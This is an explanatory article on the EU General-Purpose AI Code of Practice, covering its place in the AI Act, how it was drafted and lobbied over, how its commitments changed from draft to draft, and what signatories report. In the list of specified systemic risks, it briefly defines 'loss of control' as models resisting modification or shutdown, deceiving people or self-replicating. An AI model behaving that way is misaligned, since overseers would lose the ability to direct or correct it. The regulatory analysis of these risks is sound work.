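# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: how it was drafted, what developers report under it, and how it can be revised

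## What the Code of Practice is and its place in the AI Act

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out one way for developers of general-purpose AI models to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

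The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Act uses "provider" to mean a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter ("the Chapter") is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a source of systemic risk.

### Which models the Act covers

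Under Article 3 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different downstream products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before any release. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the working threshold at 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) during training, a total that is a rough proxy for a model's capability. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the rules bind providers wherever they are headquartered.

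A smaller group of models counts as having systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

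According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this group if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to models that do. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider should notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will (*Recital 112* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A provider may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because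 of its measured capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools.

The legislators meant the 10²⁵ compute threshold as a starting point. *Recital 111* calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding benchmarks of capability. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still uses 10²⁵. The Safety & Security Chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote it on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission to update the threshold or make the presumption quick to contest.

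For providers of models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties to those that all providers have. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives them in full:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
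- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act states them briefly and in general terms. Article 55 does not specify how many evaluations are enough, what level of risk is acceptable, or how many days "undue delay" allows.

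### The layers between the Act and a developer's practice

The Code fills in that detail. For example, Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", and the Chapter gives a provider two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code is one of several texts that affect what a provider does, and they differ in legal force.

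The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The Commission has also issued guidelines explaining how it interprets the Act, including who counts as a provider and what placing a model on the market means. For example, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they affect how the Code is interpreted, because signatories (providers that have signed it) accept in the Chapter's preamble that its terms should be interpreted consistently with AI Office guidance on the Act. New guidance can therefore change what a commitment means in practice without changing its wording.

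The European standards bodies have not yet adopted harmonised standards for general-purpose models. These are technical standards adopted at the Commission's request, and they would eventually take over the Code's role.

### What signing gives a provider, and in what sense the Code is interim

A provider that signs the Code declares that it intends to follow it. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission in return focuses its enforcement on whether the provider follows the Code, which makes supervision more predictable and reduces paperwork. A senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the provider must sign the form.

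Signing the Code brings a limited benefit. A signature does not prove compliance, and a signatory that neglects its commitments gains nothing from signing. The Code also does not replace other EU law. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* makes this point about copyright, where the wider legal obligations apply whether or not a company signs.

The Code's main limit is that relying on it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with a harmonised standard gives a provider the presumption, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question, and the regulator then has to show that the provider does not comply. A provider that relies on the Code has a recognised way to demonstrate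 compliance, but still has to demonstrate it. Article 53 has the same two-part wording for the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models.

The legislators confirmed this reading in July 2026, when they amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 41, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and says they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Some published summaries get this wrong. For example, the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in a policy database, says the Code does grant this presumption.

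The same amendment removed a power that could have given the Code more weight. Under the original Article 56(6), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The replacement paragraph, in the official text on EUR-Lex, provides only for an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, but under Recital 41, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

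The Code is "interim" only in the sense that providers can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it. The text is finished and has no expiry date, and the duties behind it are permanent. Article 55(2) does not settle whether providers could still rely on the Code for the remaining duties if the first standard covered only cybersecurity. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers, but the clause on codes refers simply to the publication of "a harmonised standard", without saying how much that standard must cover.

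A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Such a provider has the same duties as a signatory but no template that the Commission has examined in advance.

### The ten commitments and the four specified risks

Ten of the Code's twelve commitments are in the Chapter, and the "measures" under each one describe how to fulfil it. Signatories commit to (1) adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how they manage systemic risk across their models; (2) identify a model's systemic risks; (3) analyse each risk; (4) set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed; (5) put safety mitigations in place; (6) protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access; (7) give the AI Office a Model Report on the model and its risks;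 (8) assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company; (9) track and report serious incidents; and (10) document all this, and publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Commitments 2 to 6 and 9 correspond fairly directly to the four duties in Article 55. The other four, on the Framework, the Model Report, internal responsibility and documentation, concern how a company organises and records its work, and they do the most to turn a general duty into a management system. Article 55 itself does not mention a framework or a risk officer.

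For the second commitment, signatories have to look for systemic risks of their own accord, drawing on broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. They must also treat four named risks as systemic in every case. The Chapter calls these the specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials. It includes a significant lowering of the barriers that malicious actors face, or a significant increase in the harm they could do.
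- Loss of control is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model that autonomously creates or improves other AI systems.
- Cyber offence covers the enabling of large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.
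- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each of the four risks on this list, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers do not suit.

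### The adequacy assessment and the signatories

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published its opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, had to make its own assessment and also confirmed that the Code is adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that the Code can still be monitored, evaluated and adapted later.

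The finding establishes that a provider who follows the Code has addressed what the Act requires. It did not test whether the measures reduce risk, which nobody could have known at that date. The opinion also acknowledged that the Code has no formal key performance indicators, the quantitative metrics that Article 56 foresees "as appropriate", and accepted the reporting commitments as sufficient for now. Without such indicators, it will be harder to tell how well the commitments have worked.

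In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Pleias and LINAGORA. Published counts differ, partly because the Commission keeps updating the list and partly because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is separate from it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

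The total number of signatories is a poor measure of the Chapter's reach, because its ten commitments mainly affect a handful of large developers. Under Article 56(7), a provider whose models present no systemic risk may limit its adherence to the duties in Article 53, and many of the smaller signatories are unlikely to have trained a model above 10²⁵ operations.

Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code, and the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The adequacy opinion does not fully resolve the second objection, since a code can cover every obligation in the Act and still add to them.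 Whether the Code goes beyond the Act is also a separate question from how it compares with what developers, including Meta, were already doing.

### Two questions about the Code

The Act provides for the Code to improve with use, though whether it does so in practice is an empirical question. Under the amended Article 56, the AI Office is to aim for regular reports from participants on the measures they have taken and the outcomes. The Commission and the Board are to evaluate whether the Code achieves its objectives, and the AI Office is to encourage its review and adaptation, "in particular in light of emerging standards".

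To show that experience under the Code changes later requirements, one would have to find a revised Code, new guidance or a standard that differs from its predecessor because of something signatories did, reported or got wrong. Comparing the Chapter's measures with the safety policies developers had in place before July 2025 would show whether the Code required more than they were already doing.

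## How the Code was drafted and what changed from draft to draft

Thirteen experts from outside the Commission wrote the Code in a little over nine months, publishing three drafts before the final text. In the second and third drafts they added boxes explaining what they had changed and, in many cases, who had asked for the change. These boxes are the best public evidence of how comments shaped the Code. The final version, published four months after the third draft, has no such boxes.

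### The timetable and the authors

| Date | Step | Deadline for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens a call for participants and a public consultation | September 2024 |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary, an online meeting of all participants | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 28 November 2024 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 30 March 2025 |
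| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives the date of the first draft, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gives the dates of the second and third. The Act called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) that in late April the AI Office was telling participants only that the text would appear "ahead of August 2025". The Code came out ten weeks late, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

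The AI Office chose the thirteen experts to serve as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including "absence of financial interests", and for gender and geographic diversity. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three, led by nine of the thirteen experts, wrote the Safety and Security Chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

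The AI Office gave the chairs organisational support and legal advice. It also hired three outside firms to help run the process, and their role later drew a formal complaint.

### One drafting round

The first round ran as follows.

1. The chairs wrote a text. They worked from 427 responses to the public consultation and from a workshop with model providers.
2. In the week after publication, the four working groups discussed the draft, from 18 to 21 November 2024. These dates come from the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.
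3. On 22 November all participants met in a plenary.
4. Participants answered an online survey. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and gave them up to 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, for comments on the draft as a whole. They could comment on individual measures separately. The AI Office received 354 submissions.
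5. The chairs held separate workshops with model providers, and met representatives of the member states and of the European Parliament.
6. The chairs revised the text and published the second draft, five weeks after the first.

The chairs had only five weeks, from November to December 2024, to revise the first draft. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that they had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding detail. They warned that taking up a comment at this stage "does not guarantee its inclusion in the final Code", and that they might have left some passages unchanged only because they had not yet got to them.

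The second round followed the same steps and drew 336 survey responses. The chairs had more time, almost twelve weeks between drafts, and most of the large changes on public record date from this round.

The chairs took written comments on the third draft until 30 March 2025 and held further meetings. They had mentioned a fourth draft in the third but did not publish one. The next public text was the final Code, which had no boxes explaining the changes.

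### Who could do what

About 1,000 stakeholders took part. The most detailed account of how they were treated is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025. It is based on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some anonymous. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their conclusions need more care than their description of the meetings, which the Commission's own pages partly confirm.

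| Group | Ways to influence the text | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Survey, working groups, plenaries, and their own workshops with the chairs from the first round on | A small minority of all participants |
| Civil society | Survey, working groups, plenaries, and one workshop of its own after the third draft | No access to provider workshops |
| Rightsholders | Survey, working groups, plenaries | No access to provider workshops |
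| Academics | Survey, working groups, plenaries | No access to provider workshops |
| Member states | Meetings with the chairs through the AI Board, and a later say on whether the Code was adequate | No part in writing the text |

Most participants had little chance to speak in the working group meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where other participants could upvote them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. During a meeting, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or post comments. They could apply for a speaking slot, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the deadline sometimes passed before the AI Office had sent out the document under discussion.

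Participants also found it hard to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list of individual participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office never circulated minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to do so.

The companies invited to those workshops included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI. Fifteen of the companies, nearly half, were American.

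### The dispute over access and influence

The campaign groups concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) similarly called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Reporters Without Borders left the process. In March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, expressing "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the Act. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) names Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, among the signatories.

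Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the charge. He told Kroet that no one had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had an equal chance to take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of the third draft, in which it offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member states but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream industry to additional ones.

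The Act provided a legal basis for treating providers differently from other participants. Article 56(3) allows the AI Office to invite providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, and says that civil society, academia and others may support the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement to the investigators as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require civil society to be included at all. There is also a practical case for holding workshops with providers, because only the developers of large models know in detail how they test them, and a code they cannot carry out would be of little use. But this does not explain why other participants received no minutes, or why civil society had to wait until after the third draft for its own workshop. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 recalled that participants at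 that workshop were told only minor changes were still possible.

A second complaint concerned the three firms that supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). In June 2025, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who looks into maladministration in EU institutions. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. The firms prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. A slanted summary could have affected what the chairs read, but the investigators presented no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management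 whom they consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically or democratically problematic.

In June 2025, when the final text was close, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in an opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year. If their claim is right, access to the drafting was most unequal in the months when the public could see the least of it.

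The companies had the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Both complaints could be right, because Google was counting participants while the campaigners were counting meetings with the chairs. On substance, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft argued in papers that the draft's requirements went beyond the scope of the Act. In April the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

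The companies could also refuse to sign. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta said in February 2025, before the third draft existed, that it would not sign the Code. They argued that some in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let providers dilute it by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters would concede enough to get them to sign. This account of the incentives is plausible, and the drafts give some evidence of whether the chairs acted on them.

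The copyright section became weaker between the second and third drafts, but by less than the investigation suggests. The third draft kept the second draft's prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model, with an exception for models released under a free and open-source licence. The investigation says that a promise of "reasonable efforts" replaced this prohibition, but that wording replaced a different promise, to make "best efforts" to stop a model from reproducing its training material.

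### Key performance indicators

The early drafts attached key performance indicators (KPIs) to individual measures so the AI Office could check whether a signatory was keeping its promise. The first draft already had a hierarchy of measures, sub-measures and KPIs, according to AI News' *EU introduces draft regulatory guidance for AI models*.

The second draft added numerical key performance indicators (KPIs) to many of the Code's measures. One KPI was the share of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Another was the share of evaluations repeated every six months, with a target of 100% for those relevant to the highest risk tier and 50% for lower tiers. A third was whether outside researchers got access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The chairs called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments.

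The indicators varied in quality. A signatory could have scored 100% on the first indicator in the Frameworks section by writing down any procedure, however poor, for each commitment. The 30-day limit was a better test because companies could have missed it and outsiders could have checked whether they did.

The chairs had removed all the KPIs by the third draft. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. For several measures on model evaluation, they explained that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet an indicator without doing what it was supposed to measure. They also rejected a KPI based on engineering hours because they considered it unsuited to the size and structure of many providers.

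The public record only partly shows who wanted the KPIs removed. In the commitment on internal responsibility, the chairs reported complaints that the text was too prescriptive, partly because some stakeholders, whom they did not name, had read the KPIs as compulsory. For the evaluation measures, the chairs gave their own technical reason and mentioned no request to remove the KPIs. The lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory describes do not show a demand to remove every KPI, although a company that found the second draft excessive is unlikely to have objected.

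Some of the content survived in another form. The second draft had a key performance indicator (KPI) that called for larger companies to appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent. In the third draft, a similar arrangement was one way for a signatory to be presumed to have fulfilled the measure, as were several existing risk-management standards. The 30-day limit on granting researchers access disappeared, and the final Code has no KPIs.

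### The list of systemic risks

The Code lists risks that every signatory must assess, whatever the signatory thinks of its own model. The first draft listed cyber offences, biological risks, loss of control and large-scale disinformation. It also listed large-scale discrimination, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice*.

The second draft listed five "selected systemic risks": cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. It listed others below these as "additional risks for consideration", including privacy infringements, major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

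In the third draft, the chairs cut the five risks to four. They moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", and a signatory had to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable to the signatory and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The chairs also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control", the original label, because stakeholders had found it clearer.

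Google and Microsoft had each argued, in papers sent to member states, that discrimination should move to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording and concluded that they had coordinated. The papers also show that a company could reach the chairs indirectly, through governments that held their own meetings with the chairs.

The change followed the request and matched it. This is the strongest case of apparent company influence in the drafts, but it isn't proof, because the chairs gave a legal reason that would hold without any lobbying. They wrote that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. The Act does define systemic risk as specific to those capabilities, and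 a weak model can discriminate as readily as a strong one. The counter-argument is that a single biased model can carry its bias into thousands of products, which fits the Act's wording about harm that spreads along the value chain. The chairs had accepted that reasoning in December, when their second draft described models "potentially transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems".

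The description of manipulation risk also changed, with less public argument. The second draft mentioned large-scale election interference and distortions of public discourse. The third described the risk as the distortion of people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm on a large scale, and gave fraud and the manipulation of high-stakes decision makers as examples. It no longer mentioned elections in the definition, and it put "risk to democratic processes" on the list of other risks. The chairs wrote that they had "refined and expanded" the descriptions, but did not say who, if anyone, had asked for this.

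Under the second draft, signatories committed to consider the additional risks outside the main list but did not have to select any of them. The third draft required a signatory to select such a risk if the two conditions applied, which made it somewhat firmer on paper for privacy or the environment. Critics who described everything outside the main list as optional were therefore only partly right. Van der Geest objected to the first condition because the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

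The final Chapter kept the same four risks and did not add discrimination back, despite the letter from members of Parliament and the protests of civil society groups. The final text does require each signatory to look for further risks in broad categories that include fundamental rights. This may be a partial response to the critics, but the chairs gave no public explanation.

### Independent external evaluation

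The chairs had the most trouble reconciling comments on whether outsiders should test a model before its release. After the first draft, some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers told the chairs that there were still few qualified assessors, and that mandatory testing might be unnecessary and onerous and could turn into a system of prior approval. Other groups insisted on mandatory external testing before deployment.

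The second draft required a signatory to bring in qualified external assessors for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on internal assessment and explain why in its report. The chairs stressed that companies were free to disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

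The basic rule was broader in the third draft, which required external assessors to examine every systemic risk the signatory had identified, unless the model was similarly safe to an existing one or was a "safely derived model", such as a compressed version of a model that had already gone through the process. The chairs added the second exemption after comments from some stakeholders. When they first defined "safely derived model", they warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

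The chairs made other concessions. The duty would apply only from 2 November 2025, because stakeholders still thought there were too few assessors. Companies could turn down an assessor who would not protect trade secrets. After stakeholders objected to the AI Office being on the list of possible assessors, the chairs also made clear that it need not be involved in testing before release.

On other points the third draft was stricter than the second. A company that found no assessor had to count the missing assessment as added uncertainty when it decided whether the risk was acceptable. It needed assessors' permission to store and analyse what they typed into its model. An outside researcher who found a flaw after release would have to wait at most 30 days before publishing, down from the 60 allowed by a key performance indicator in the second draft. But the third draft replaced "non-restrictive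 access" to released models with access through a programming interface, with tighter conditions for versions without safeguards.

The final Chapter moved the duty of external evaluation from a separate commitment to an appendix on model evaluations. The duty does not apply if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The core of the March text survived, as did the exception for similarly safe or safer models, which gives companies the most discretion. The amount of external testing depends on how they judge similarity.

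Comments from both sides clearly shaped this provision. Providers obtained exemptions, delay and protection for trade secrets, while supporters of mandatory testing kept testing as the default. In their boxes, the chairs attribute most of the March changes to "stakeholders" in general, so it is impossible to tell how many of the concessions were prompted by the companies.

### The report to the AI Office

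Every draft required signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model, and companies objected to parts of it from the beginning. In the first draft it was called the Safety and Security Report, and it had to match what the company used internally to decide whether to develop or release the model. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that if internal papers had to go to the regulator, legal departments might require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The chairs dropped the matching requirement in the second draft, which instead required signatories to set out the reasoning that justified the release.

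Providers also worried that a report due before release might look like a request for permission, so the chairs specified that it was due by the time the model went on the market. The second draft still encouraged providers to send it two weeks early. The chairs removed that encouragement from the third draft without explaining why.

They also changed how often signatories would have to update the report. Some stakeholders had understood the second draft to require an update at least every six months. The third draft tied updates to material changes that undermined the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, such as a jump in capabilities or a serious incident. The final text brought back a six-monthly update for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions, although some had preferred updates only after material changes. The public record does not show who argued for the six-monthly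 update.

The third draft changed what companies had to report. It added a description of how the company intends the model to behave, for example which instructions it should prioritize. It also now required companies to compare risk with and without safeguards only "as appropriate", because of feedback that some safeguards are part of the training and cannot sensibly be removed. Smaller companies no longer had to report on several aspects of their evaluations.

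After the first draft, providers objected that publishing the reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act, and the chairs narrowed the requirement in the next two drafts. The second draft allowed companies to withhold sensitive commercial information and to publish a model card or system card, the kind of summary developers typically release with a model. The third required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chairs noted that publishing such documents was "already a common practice in the industry" and gave alignment with the Act as the reason for the change. The final text keeps this condition, so it requires less publication than the chairs described as common practice.

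### From sixteen commitments to ten

The second draft had nineteen commitments for models with systemic risk, the third had sixteen, and the final Chapter has ten. The content shrank less than the number of commitments did, because between the second and third drafts the chairs moved the list of risks to an appendix, merged evidence collection into risk analysis, and combined the evaluation of risk with the decision whether to proceed.

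Seven of the third draft's sixteen commitments are no longer separate commitments in the final text. Two merged into one, and the other five became parts of other provisions.

| Commitment in the third draft | Where the duty is in the final text |
|---|---|
| Assessment along the whole model lifecycle | Measure 1.2, on implementing the Framework |
| Adequacy assessments | Measure 1.3, for the Framework as a whole |
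| Independent external assessors | Appendix on model evaluations, and the measure on monitoring after release |
| Non-retaliation against workers | Measure 8.3, on a healthy risk culture |
| Notifications to the AI Office | Measure 1.4 for the Framework, Commitment 7 for the Model Report |
| Documentation; public transparency | Commitment 10 |

Most of this is reorganisation. The duty to assess a model during development, for instance, is as prominent in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* as it was in the March draft. Signatories have to run lighter evaluations at defined trigger points, such as stages of training, and a full assessment before release. They no longer commit in the Code to notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold, but Article 52 of the Act still requires it.

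Two changes went further. The first seems to have removed an assessment of each new model that signatories would have sent to the AI Office early in its development. The third draft required it within four weeks of the notification that the model had met or would meet the threshold. It would have covered forecasts of the model's capabilities, plans for testing and safeguards, and any risks expected before release, for example where AI was speeding up the company's researchers fivefold. If significant risks arose during development, the company would have had to update the assessment at set milestones. Under the final text, a signatory must still confirm its general Framework within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release, but the Framework covers the company's approach and planned measures rather than the progress of one model.

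A likely reason for this appears in the third draft. Many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had complained that the second draft's six-monthly assessments created paperwork without a matching gain in safety. The chairs had already removed one kind of assessment in response and wrote that they expected to streamline the commitment further. They probably dropped the early report on each model when they did so, though nobody recorded the decision. Dropping that report matters more than the change in the number of commitments, because it would have shown the AI Office a risky model while the company was still building it.

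The second change concerns workers who report risks. In the second draft, the chairs restated the main duties of the EU's whistleblower directive after various stakeholders asked for this. Other stakeholders then warned that a paraphrase could conflict with the directive, while several small companies and civil society groups supported keeping a reference to it. In the third draft, the chairs moved the reference to the directive into an explanatory passage and wrote a short commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers. The final text weakens that commitment by listing non-retaliation as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. In the statement they published with the Chapter, however, the chairs called whistleblower protection a gap in the law and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

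### What the drafts show about the effect of comments

The chairs changed the text in response to comments, often within weeks, and usually gave their reasons. In at least four boxes of the second draft, they attributed objections to providers. These objections concerned external assessment, estimates of training compute, and the timing and publication of the Model Report. Each time, the chairs changed the text at least partly as the companies wanted. They did not credit civil society with an equally clear series of changes in the boxes.

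Incident reporting became considerably stricter, so not every change favoured industry. Stakeholders wanted clearer deadlines, and the chairs replaced a general promise to avoid undue delay with limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The chairs also removed a passage that let companies concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, after some stakeholders objected to it. Several thought 12 months was too short to keep incident records, so the chairs extended the period to 36 months. Broad agreement that incident reporting belonged in the Code probably made it easier to tighten the rules. Most of the relief for companies came from changes to how often they had to assess and report, and to what they had to publish.

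A third influence was the Act itself, which limited what the chairs could require. In July 2025 they wrote of "challenging legal constraints". The AI Office had noted in the second draft that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines, because the definition has to apply to every provider, not only to signatories. The drafters had to produce a tool for complying with the Act, so the argument most likely to persuade them was that a measure exceeded it. This makes it difficult to separate companies' lobbying from legal advice, and both favoured the same outcome on discrimination and on publication.

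The chairs' account of their reasons is also incomplete. They wrote of "stakeholders" far more often than of any particular group, and their boxes name no company or organisation. No public explanation exists for the changes made between March and July 2025, including the removal of the early report on each model and the return of the six-monthly update. The survey responses and the minutes of the provider workshops would help to establish who asked for which changes.

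Almost all of these comments were predictions about what would be too costly or too easy to evade, made before anyone had worked under the Code. Some drew on experience, such as when providers pointed to the shortage of outside assessors or the chairs cited the system cards that companies already published. But no signatory had yet sent the AI Office a Model Report, so nobody could know whether the reports would contain what the regulator needed. The third draft anticipated some mistakes and came with advice to the AI Office on regular reviews.

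## What developers must report to the AI Office

A company that signs the Chapter gives the AI Office two main documents, the Framework and the Model Report. The Framework covers the whole company. In the Model Report, the company applies the Framework to one model and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. One Model Report can cover several models if the company's work on one can't be understood without the others. The company reports serious incidents separately, and those reports have their own deadlines.

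The AI Office needs both documents to judge a release. For example, if a model could substantially help a novice build a biological weapon, a company's Framework might allow it on the market only with certain safeguards. The Model Report then has to show whether the new model could give that much help and, if so, whether the safeguards work.

### The Framework

Measure 1.1 lists the contents of the Framework. In the European Commission's text of the Chapter, a signatory describes its current and planned risk processes in general terms and then adds:

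- the trigger points at which it runs quick evaluations, which can be automated, and its reasons for choosing them. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, or the users and tools that the model has access to;
- its criteria for acceptable risk, including the risk tiers, and why meeting them makes the risk acceptable;
- the safeguards and security measures it would need at each tier;
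- estimates of when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process;
- who in the company is responsible for which part of risk management;
- how it will update the Framework.

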